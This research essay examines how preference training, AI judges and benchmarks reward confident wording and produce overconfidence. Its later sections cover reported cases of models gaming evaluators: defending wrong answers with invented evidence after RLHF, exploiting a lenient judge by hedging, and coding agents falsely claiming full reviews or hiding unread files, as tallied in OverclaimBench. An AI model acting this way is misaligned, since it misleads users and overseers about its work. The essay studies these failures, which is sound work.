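The judge almost never chose a wrong answer over a correct one because of tone, but when both answers were correct, it nearly always chose between them by tone. It could have declared a tie, as it usually did when both answers were wrong. Datta and Baitalik call assertiveness a tie-breaker.

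A rater who values truth would also prefer the assertive right answer to the hedged right one, so most of this behavior is defensible outside a test of correctness. The clearer fault is in the second row, where the assertive wrong answer won 9.1% of the time and the hedged wrong answer 2.3%. When the answer was right, the assertive version won 99.7% of the time and the hedged version never did. An assistant trained on such pairs would therefore have no reason to hedge, even when its answer is probably wrong.

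These results come from one small judge with one prompt, and all the questions were short and factual. The reference answers may also have biased the judge toward assertive wording, because a direct answer looks more like a short reference than one that begins with "I think". More importantly, a judge with an answer key can easily tell right from wrong. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had no key, and on average they preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one 56% of the time, compared with 0.2% here. Other differences between the studies may matter, but tone probably has more influence when a judge has no answer key.

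### Why single scoring and comparison can disagree

GPT-4o-mini appears to have no bias against hedged answers when it scores them one at a time, but an almost total bias when it compares them with assertive ones. A slight preference for assertive answers could produce both results. Suppose the judge would give a correct assertive answer 97 points out of 100 and a correct hedged one 95, and accepts anything above 50. It would accept both when scoring them separately, so no bias would show, but it would pick the assertive answer every time when comparing the two.

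*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where comparisons look decisive even though the scores of the individual answers barely differ. Scoring answers on a finer scale would reveal more than marking them correct or incorrect, but it could still miss a difference that a direct comparison reveals.

Pairwise comparison can also make a slight preference look very strong. With ties counted as half a win for each side, the Bradley-Terry formula turns 1,276 wins and 4 ties into a reward difference of about 6.5, compared with 0.18 for raters' choices between plain and hedged texts. The formula estimates the size of a preference from how consistently one side wins. Human raters vary, so a weak preference produces a win rate close to one half. But a judge that applies a two-point preference every time produces the same win rate as a judge with a strong preference.

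But single scoring is sometimes more sensitive to hedging than comparison. In EMBER, hedging lowered GPT-4o's results by 19 points in single scoring and only 5 in comparisons. Each comparison paired a correct response with an incorrect one, so the difference in correctness usually outweighed the tone. Comparisons are most sensitive to tone when the answers are otherwise equal.

Such close pairs are common when a model is accurate. Suppose two answers to the same question are independent. If the model is right 60% of the time, both answers will be right 36% of the time and exactly one will be right 48% of the time. At 95% accuracy, both will be right 90% of the time and exactly one about 10%. Answers to the same question actually tend to be right or wrong together, which makes close pairs even more common. As models improve, a judge's tie-breaker can decide a larger share of the labels, provided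 the answers still differ in tone. These labels count as much as any others in training if developers keep only the winner of each pair.

### Human labels or earlier training

A reward model could learn to penalize hedges from its preference labels or inherit the tendency from the language model it started as. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write that the penalty can be traced to human annotation, citing Zhou and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues. The cited studies found similar biases in human judgments but didn't test whether the labels caused the reward models' penalty.

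Direct imitation does not easily explain the results of Leng and colleagues, because datasets for training reward models generally contain no confidence scores. The models may have learned a preference from ordinary wording and extended it to confidence scores, or they may have acquired the preference before they saw any preference labels.

Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the labels fixed and changing the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this for values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same data with the same settings. The Llama versions tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favored words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models had the same difference, and it persisted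 during preference training.

Comparing the three Skywork models is a rough version of this test for hedges. They share a training procedure but have different starting models, and they lost between 23.1 and 30.6 points when the right answer was hedged. The starting model may account for some of this spread, though the models also differ in size. The large penalty in all three may have come from their shared preference data, or all three starting models may already have had it.

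Changing the training labels can apparently also shift how a reward model treats hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that a reward model's preferences initially had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in hedging between two answers. After training on pairs whose chosen answers contained more hedges, the correlation rose to 0.26. However, the chosen answers were also longer and often contained an exclamation mark, so the hedges may not have caused the whole change.

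A reward model can also exaggerate a bias in its labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and compared the choices of people and reward models on the same pairs. Across five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. In the training data, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer contained it, yet the reward models disagreed with most people about jargon in more than half of the test pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test hedges, but plain texts beat hedged ones at almost the same rate, 54.5%, in the older datasets, and this small imbalance might be enough to produce a large penalty for hedging.

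With AI judges, the two explanations are harder to separate. A judge is usually a chat model trained partly on human preferences, so it may pass human bias on to new labels. The judges in EMBER penalized hedges on a task where people didn't, but they may still have learned the habit from preference labels given by human raters who had no answer key.

Developers sometimes penalize hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training an image-captioning model with an AI judge that was too lenient toward hedges, so the model could exploit it by hedging systematically. To correct for this, the developers multiplied the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a permitted number, so five extra hedges reduced it to 61% of its original value.

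A more decisive experiment on hedges would turn several language models into reward models by training each on the same preference pairs. In one version of the data, hedged answers would win as often as equally good plain ones, and in another they would win more often. If the reward models still penalized hedges after training on the balanced version, that would suggest the penalty came from the language models' earlier training, especially if it differed between them. If the penalty disappeared with the balanced version and reversed with the other, that would suggest it came from the labels. Comparing the reward models with human choices on the same test pairs would then show whether the models had copied people's preferences or exaggerated them.

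## How training can enlarge a small rating bias

Even a slight preference for confident answers in a reward model can greatly change the assistant trained on it. RLHF trains the assistant to write whatever scores highest, rather than to choose confident answers only as often as raters did. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the assistant can change.

### From a slight preference to a large change in wording

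Let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster.

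Suppose a model hedges 30% of its answers to a question and states the rest plainly, and raters prefer plain answers to equally good hedged ones 54.5% of the time. That is roughly the rate in the preference datasets, and it gives a reward gap of about 0.18. Training then divides the odds of a hedged answer by exp(0.18/β), which is the raters' ratio of 54.5/45.5, or about 1.2, raised to the power 1/β.

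| Penalty β | Training divides the odds of hedging by | Hedged share (30% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 1% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by the raters' ratio, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by that ratio to the tenth power. DPO has the same solution because its implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. If a model fits the raters' choices exactly, its implicit reward gap is 0.18, and dividing that gap by β gives the same change in the log odds.

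The figures depend on the strong assumptions that hedged and plain answers differ only in wording, that the reward model has learned exactly the raters' gap, and that training continues until it reaches the best policy. If the reward model exaggerated the gap to 0.36, the effect would be the same as halving β. The figures also assume that the starting share applies to each question. If the model always hedged on 30% of questions and never on the rest, the formula would change nothing, because it only reweights answers the model already gives.

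Actual training often stops well short of the optimum. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B with DPO at three values of β, then asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training, and afterwards 1,595 at β = 0.2, 1,630 at β = 0.1 and 1,701 at β = 0.05. The count rose as β fell, as the formula would suggest, but only slightly. The experiment is only a loose check on the illustration, because the training was a single pass over 3,000 pairs and the researchers measured internal confidence instead of hedging.

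### When asserting an answer pays

The first illustration leaves out whether the answer is right. Raters also mark down the errors they notice, so training also pushes a model to hedge when it may be wrong. This push is stronger when raters notice errors more often.

In a second illustration, a hedge always costs h = 0.18 in reward. An asserted error costs 1, but only if the rater catches it, which happens with probability d. A hedged error costs nothing beyond the hedge. If p is the chance that the answer is right, asserting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × d. Asserting therefore pays when

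(1 − p) × d < h, or p > 1 − h/d

| Share of asserted errors that raters catch (d) | Asserting pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 |
| 57% | 0.68 |
| 21% | 0.14 |
| 9% | No threshold: asserting always pays |

The last three rates are the shares of factual errors that raters flagged in cautious, baseline and assertive answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. The 57% row represents a more attentive rater, since raters flagged a far smaller share of the errors in assertive answers. With perfect detection, the threshold is close to the 80% that suits a reader who considers a confident error four times as bad as a needless hedge. At 21% detection, a model can get a higher average rating by asserting an answer that is probably wrong. The threshold disappears once d falls to 0.18, the rating penalty for hedging.

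How often raters catch errors also depends on the model's tone. As the model starts to assert more, its errors become harder to catch, which lowers the threshold for the next round of training.

The penalty of 1 for a caught error is arbitrary. It reduces an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 27%. With a penalty of 10, the threshold would be 0.8 even if raters caught only 9% of errors. But pairwise comparisons can't produce a penalty that large. Suppose a right and a wrong answer are otherwise equal, 9% of raters notice the error and always choose the right answer, and the other 91% choose at random. The right answer then wins 9% + 45.5% = 54.5% of the comparisons.

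That is the same rate at which plain answers beat hedged ones in the first illustration. A reward model that learned both preferences would lower the reward by about 0.18 for either a false claim or a hedge. A model trained on that reward would then score higher on average by asserting any answer with some chance of being right, no matter how strongly the few raters who noticed the error objected to it.

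### Approval that rises faster than correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect judgments makes it better or only more convincing. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on Deepseek-Coder 7B wrote programs.

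For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the task. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

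People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
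|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators judged only correctness and had money at stake, which suggests that they missed these errors rather than forgiving them.

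This result can occur without a preference for confident wording. Training on two unit tests, which reward no particular tone, produced the largest rise in approval. The programs became harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, but they still failed on other inputs. In the reading task, the model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and subtle errors of reasoning.

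The study therefore supports the second illustration better than the first. When people catch few errors, training can push a model toward errors they miss, and an assertive tone is one of several ways to hide those errors. Evaluators with no time limit labeled the training data for the task-specific reward model, so giving labelers more time may not be enough.

### Confidence before and after training

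OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early account of how RLHF affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training worsens calibration, even when accuracy improves. The result made overconfidence a recognized side effect of RLHF, but it doesn't identify the cause, because comparing a base model with a finished assistant combines the effects of every training stage in between.

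It is also unclear how far the result applies to current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

To examine the stages separately, Huang and colleagues compared four versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks each answer, so no rater or AI judge chooses between answers. The table uses the same 95% cutoff for confidence as before, and its final column shows the share of confident answers that were right.

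| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 96% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 92% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 88% |
| After verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold, while confident right answers increased about fourfold, so high confidence became a weaker sign of being right. DPO contributed the largest single increase, 1.63 percentage points. Fine-tuning and verifiable rewards, which used no preference comparisons, together contributed 1.92 points, more than half of the rise.

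The cutoff applies to the average probability of a token, and the answers were about three tokens long. Three tokens with a probability of 95% each give the whole answer a probability of about 86%, so an accuracy of 87% doesn't by itself prove that the final model is overconfident. The drop in accuracy from 96% is better evidence of a change.

The paper's accuracy figures also conflict. In one table, Mistral 7B's accuracy on the two question sets combined falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction training. In another, its accuracy rises on both sets, from 28.5% to 38.2% on one and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. The counts of confident errors for the same base model also differ between tables. The direction of the main result is consistent across models and agrees with earlier work, but the exact multiples are doubtful.

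Both the GPT-4 result and these counts concern the model's internal confidence, measured by token probabilities, which raters can't see. Raters who prefer assertive wording can therefore reduce hedging directly, but they can change these probabilities only indirectly. If all overconfidence came from raters' taste in wording, such a large change in token probabilities would be surprising.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

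*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors partly to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. This is the same incentive as in the last row of the threshold table, although here the marker catches every error.

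Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One signals uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, while the other is similar but always guesses when unsure. The second scores higher on most current benchmarks, so developers who optimize for those benchmarks will prefer it. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

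The incentive from accuracy benchmarks mainly affects whether a model answers and how specific its answer is. It encourages a model to guess "September 30" even when it can only narrow the date to autumn. But an automatic marker that extracts the final answer usually ignores "I think", so benchmarks give a model little incentive to drop hedges. Raters who prefer confident answers do create that incentive. If a model answered every question both before and after training but hedged less afterward, rater bias would be the more likely cause. A drop in refusals alone could come from either benchmarks or rater bias.

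Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make errors even without any later training. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The researchers expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of those in the training text appear only once. Raters don't cause these errors, though they may affect how the model words them. Preference training can even reduce some errors. The researchers cite evidence that RLHF and DPO made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model can therefore make fewer errors after this training and still state the remaining ones too confidently.

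### Fine-tuning texts and the chat format

A model fine-tuned on example answers that rarely hedge will learn to hedge rarely before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 series, confident errors quadrupled during fine-tuning. This is only indirect support, because the researchers measured token probabilities and didn't count hedges in the example answers. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found evidence against this, since the fine-tuned version still favored hedges.

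The effects of fine-tuning and rater bias can also compound. The model in the first illustration started out hedging 30% of its answers. If fine-tuning had already reduced that share to 5%, preference training at β = 0.1 would reduce it to less than 1%. Comparing only the original model with the finished one would make the whole fall look like an effect of RLHF, although fine-tuning caused most of it.

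The chat format is another possible cause of lost calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the loss to it and cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). That study found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format by removing the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. They counted confident errors for the base model, and for the instruction-tuned model both with and without the template. The last column shows the share of the increase that disappeared without the template.

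| Model | Base | Tuned, bare question | Tuned, chat template | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 66% |

The paper concludes that most of the increase comes from changes to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But for two of the three models, removing the template eliminated most of the increase, which suggests otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompts included two worked examples, while the questions without the template included none. The template also probably has this effect only because developers trained the models with it, so format and training aren't fully separate causes.

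### A training objective that raises confidence by itself

DPO could make a model more confident even if every label were correct. Each training pair has one winner and one loser, and the loss is −ln σ(m), where m is β times the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between them, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap further always lowers it. Huang and colleagues prove this and argue that, where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, this pressure pushes its probabilities toward certainty.

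The proof covers one pair with one label. When similar pairs have opposite labels, they move m in opposite directions, and the effects balance at m = ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the first kind of answer. This is the finite gap in the first illustration. The gap grows without limit only if similar pairs always have the same winner, or if training runs long enough for the model to memorize each label. In a stress test of ten passes over the same pairs, Mistral 7B's confident errors rose from 1,615 before training to 2,409 after eight passes, and its accuracy also fell. Because the training was so long, this result is weak evidence about the effect of a single pass.

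*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a related explanation based on the training loss. It compares a base version of Mistral 7B with a fine-tuned version and one that also received DPO, and finds the DPO version significantly miscalibrated and the other two better calibrated. Base training and fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO's loss isn't proper, because it rewards ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one. But DPO also introduced new preference data, so the comparison can't rule out biased labels as a cause.

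*Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective because its labels came from an answer key. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on school mathematics problems. One version learned to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. Another learned to prefer correct verdicts on proposed answers, with PASS for right answers and FAIL for wrong ones. Each model then solved new problems and checked its own answers.

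| Model | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Own right answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Trained on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Trained on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both versions flagged fewer of their own errors, even though one had been trained to check answers. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes models more confident in their outputs. The labels were based on an answer key, so they couldn't reflect raters' taste for assertive wording. DPO can therefore make a model flag fewer of its errors without that bias in the labels. However, the original model had already received instruction training and may have kept earlier biases.

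The samples are small. The percentages represent 40 of 59 errors before training, 21 of 47 after training on solutions and 19 of 41 after training on verdicts. The first drop, 23 points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 42 points.

Some of that drop may also reflect which errors remained. The version trained on solutions made 12 fewer errors. If the original model would have flagged all 12, it would have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. That would explain about a third of the drop.

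The version trained on verdicts rejected about 11% of all its answers, down from 23% before training, and its rejections were more often justified (68%, up from 51%). If most of the proposed answers in its training data were right, PASS would usually have been the correct verdict, and the model could have learned to favor it. Training can therefore teach a model to express less doubt even when every label is accurate.

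In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three training methods on the same benchmark data, also without raters. They started from Qwen3 4B and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option or, for open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The figures below are averages over seven tasks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, and AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

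| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues found that calibration error fell under both GRPO and DPO, so only DPO's AUC supports their conclusion that the two methods made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, which may have left little room for further damage. The comparison shows that the choice of objective has a large effect when the data are the same. Calibration error after fine-tuning was about a quarter of what it was after GRPO, and neither method involved a rater.

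### Isolating the reward model's preference

To test whether rater bias is a cause, an experiment has to keep the training method the same and change the preference. Leng and colleagues did this for stated confidence by training two assistants on the same prompts with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. One assistant was trained with an ordinary reward model, which favored high scores on good and bad answers alike, and the other with a corrected reward model that favored high scores only on good answers.

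On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the Llama 3 8B assistant had a calibration error of 0.222 with the ordinary reward model and 0.121 with the corrected one. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.1%. When the assistants answered without writing out their reasoning, the corrected reward model led to a lower calibration error in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The algorithm and prompts were the same, so the reward model's preference must have caused the difference.

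Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than it was after fine-tuning, but their results depend on whether the training prompts ask for confidence scores. When none do, calibration error rises in 7 of the 12 combinations and falls in 5. When some do, it rises in 10 of 12. The formula predicts this difference, because a reward model's preference for high confidence scores can't favor one answer over another if no answer contains a score.

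The experiment shows that a biased reward model makes an assistant overstate its confidence, but it doesn't show that raters caused the bias, which may have come from the reward model's earlier training.

Huang and colleagues provide a rough test of how human and AI labels affect confident errors. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has AI-made labels, and separately on 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has human labels, with all other settings the same. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training, 1,630 after training on the AI-labeled data, and 1,718 after training on the human-labeled data.

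Movva and colleagues found that answers in Anthropic's data had a lower win rate when they expressed uncertainty or deflected, so the larger count is consistent with rater bias. But average calibration error was lower with the human labels (0.362 against 0.377), and the two datasets contain different prompts and answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that conversational data is harder for the model to fit.

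None of these experiments changed how raters treat hedges and then trained an assistant on the resulting ratings. Such a test would start from one fine-tuned model and one set of answer pairs that differ only in wording. It would label the pairs twice, with plain answers winning 54.5% of the time in the first set of labels and half the time in the second. If the rating bias matters as much as the first illustration suggests, training on the first set should sharply reduce the share of hedged answers, and reduce it further at lower values of β. Training on the second should leave the share near its starting level. A similar fall under both would suggest that the training objective is the cause.

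## Confident closing summaries and overstated conclusions

Training that rewards sure-sounding answers could affect the closing summary most, because the summary describes the model's conclusions and actions. The summary is especially important when the model works as an agent, opening files, running commands and editing documents over many steps, because the user may see little else. An overclaim is a statement in the summary that goes beyond what the agent's record of its work supports.

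The argument that raters' preferences cause overclaims has four premises:

1. The ending weighs heavily in a rater's overall judgment.
2. The rater often sees the closing summary but can't cheaply check the work behind it.
3. Raters score a summary without hedges higher.
4. Training strengthens whatever raters score higher.

If all four hold, models will learn to write conclusions that sound more certain than their work justifies. The fourth follows from how RLHF and DPO reweight answers, but the other three need evidence specifically about closing summaries.

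### How much the ending counts

The first premise draws on the peak-end rule, which states that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* traces the rule to a 1993 experiment in which participants watched short film clips and moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt. Together, their most extreme and final ratings best predicted how they later rated the whole clip. The length of an experience has little influence on such ratings, an effect that *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* calls duration neglect.

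The peak-end rule describes remembered feelings, and it has limits. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the influence of peaks and ends fades within weeks, but this hardly matters for raters because they give their scores at once. The classic demonstrations, however, involved strong feelings, such as the pain of a medical procedure. When people in three national samples rated an ordinary day, they largely ignored how it ended. Reading a report on a software repair is probably more like an ordinary day than a painful procedure.

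Research on dialogues gives mixed support for the idea that endings matter most. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) notes that psychology predicts people will give extra weight to the beginning and end of a conversation, and more to the end when they judge without delay. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites work by Gooding and Grefenstette for the view that early turns shape perceived quality most. It proposes a scoring scheme with a separate weight for the first two turns, but its main settings weight all ten turns equally, so its main results don't test that view.

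Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had crowd raters judge 40 conversations in which one party recommended films to the other. A successful recommendation in the final turn counted more toward the raters' overall impression than one in an earlier turn. In 10.8% of their comments, raters gave success at the end as a reason for their score. They were responding to a recommendation that the user accepted, not to a confident tone.

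The best experimental evidence comes from *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024), a study that randomly assigned 257 people to a chatbot that failed on their first, second or third task, or on none. The failed task was the same in each position. Overall trust averaged about 5.2 without a failure, and 4.3, 3.9 and 3.5 after a failure on the first, second and third task respectively. A failure at the end therefore lowered trust about twice as much as one at the beginning. Trust in the chatbot on the failed task itself was equally low wherever that task came, so the difference arose when people formed an overall judgment.

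Only one of these studies, *Tartan* (2018), concerns the wording of an ending. It describes a conversational bot built for an Amazon competition. Users rated conversations 11% higher when they ended with the bot's goodbye routine than when Amazon's software cut them off. The researchers didn't assign the endings at random, so the users whose conversations ended abruptly may already have been more eager to leave.

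Nobody seems to have measured how much an answer's closing summary affects its rating, so the first premise relies on evidence from other settings. The summary's weight affects the size of the predicted effect more than its direction. In the earlier illustration of RLHF, a reward gap of 0.18 between plain and hedged wording reduced the share of hedged answers from 30% to 7% at β = 0.1. If the closing summary determined only 30% of the reward, the gap would be 0.054, and the share of hedged closings would fall from 30% to 20%. A rater who reads only an agent's final report gives the ending all the weight, whether or not the peak-end rule applies.

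### What a rater can check

Developers who hand a task to an agent often read little besides its report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and stated that they would now exist when needed. The user discovered that the code didn't work by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Only then did the agent find that its routine discarded every command, because each one began with a comment.

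Checking takes effort even when a user already suspects a problem. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. These times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking.

Users also expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and extracted 6,623 descriptions of agents mishandling a delegated task. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The researchers then showed 73 experienced users written scenarios of 23 kinds of failure, and the users rated the more severe kinds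 as harder to notice. The study didn't test whether they would actually notice these failures, and the Reddit count leaves out false reports that users believed.

Checking an agent's report against the record of its actions can work well. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's preceding actions and their results. Their taxonomy of common misstatements guides the comparison. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, against a baseline in which the same model simply looked for unfaithful claims.

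| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (combines both kinds of error, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The researchers who wrote the taxonomy also labeled the test claims, which may have favored their detector. Still, even the baseline caught more than half of the unfaithful claims. The difficulty in the second premise therefore comes from limited access and effort. A rater who has the record and time to read it, or a tool that reads it, can find many of the false claims that can't be detected from the report alone.

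Without such a check, overclaiming can earn a higher score even if raters have no preference for confident wording. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a review that is complete or that the rater wrongly believes is complete, 0.6 to an incomplete review that admits the gap, and 0 to a false claim of completeness that the rater catches. If the rater catches false claims with probability d, an agent that left some files unread averages 1 − d by claiming the review is complete, which is more than the 0.6 it would get for admitting the gap whenever d is below 0.4. This rater only prefers finished work to unfinished work, which is sensible. The second premise can therefore support much of the conclusion without the third.

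### How often closing reports overclaim

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench to measure the difference between what agents do and what they report. Its five review tasks are planning a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure code, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files in a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, without pressuring them to hide anything.

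The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. An AI judge then compared the delivered report with the list of unread files. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unread. In these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, so it misled the user in 80.4%. The last three columns below are shares of the incomplete reviews, rounded to whole percentages.

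| Model | Left a file unread | Falsely claimed a full review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
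| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100. Grok usually misled users by keeping silent and rarely made a false claim, while Fable 5 usually made a false claim and was almost never silent. Counting only false statements would make Grok look like by far the most honest model, even though it misled users about as often as Fable 5 when reviews were incomplete.

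These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. But their standard for reading a file was lenient. In 17.8% of the runs they counted as complete, the model had read less than half of the lines, and they didn't treat a claim of full review in those runs as false.

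Overclaims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. This is mainly because agents can't report what they haven't read. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The 1.8-fold difference therefore reflects the risk of believing a false report, and doesn't show that making one worsens the work.

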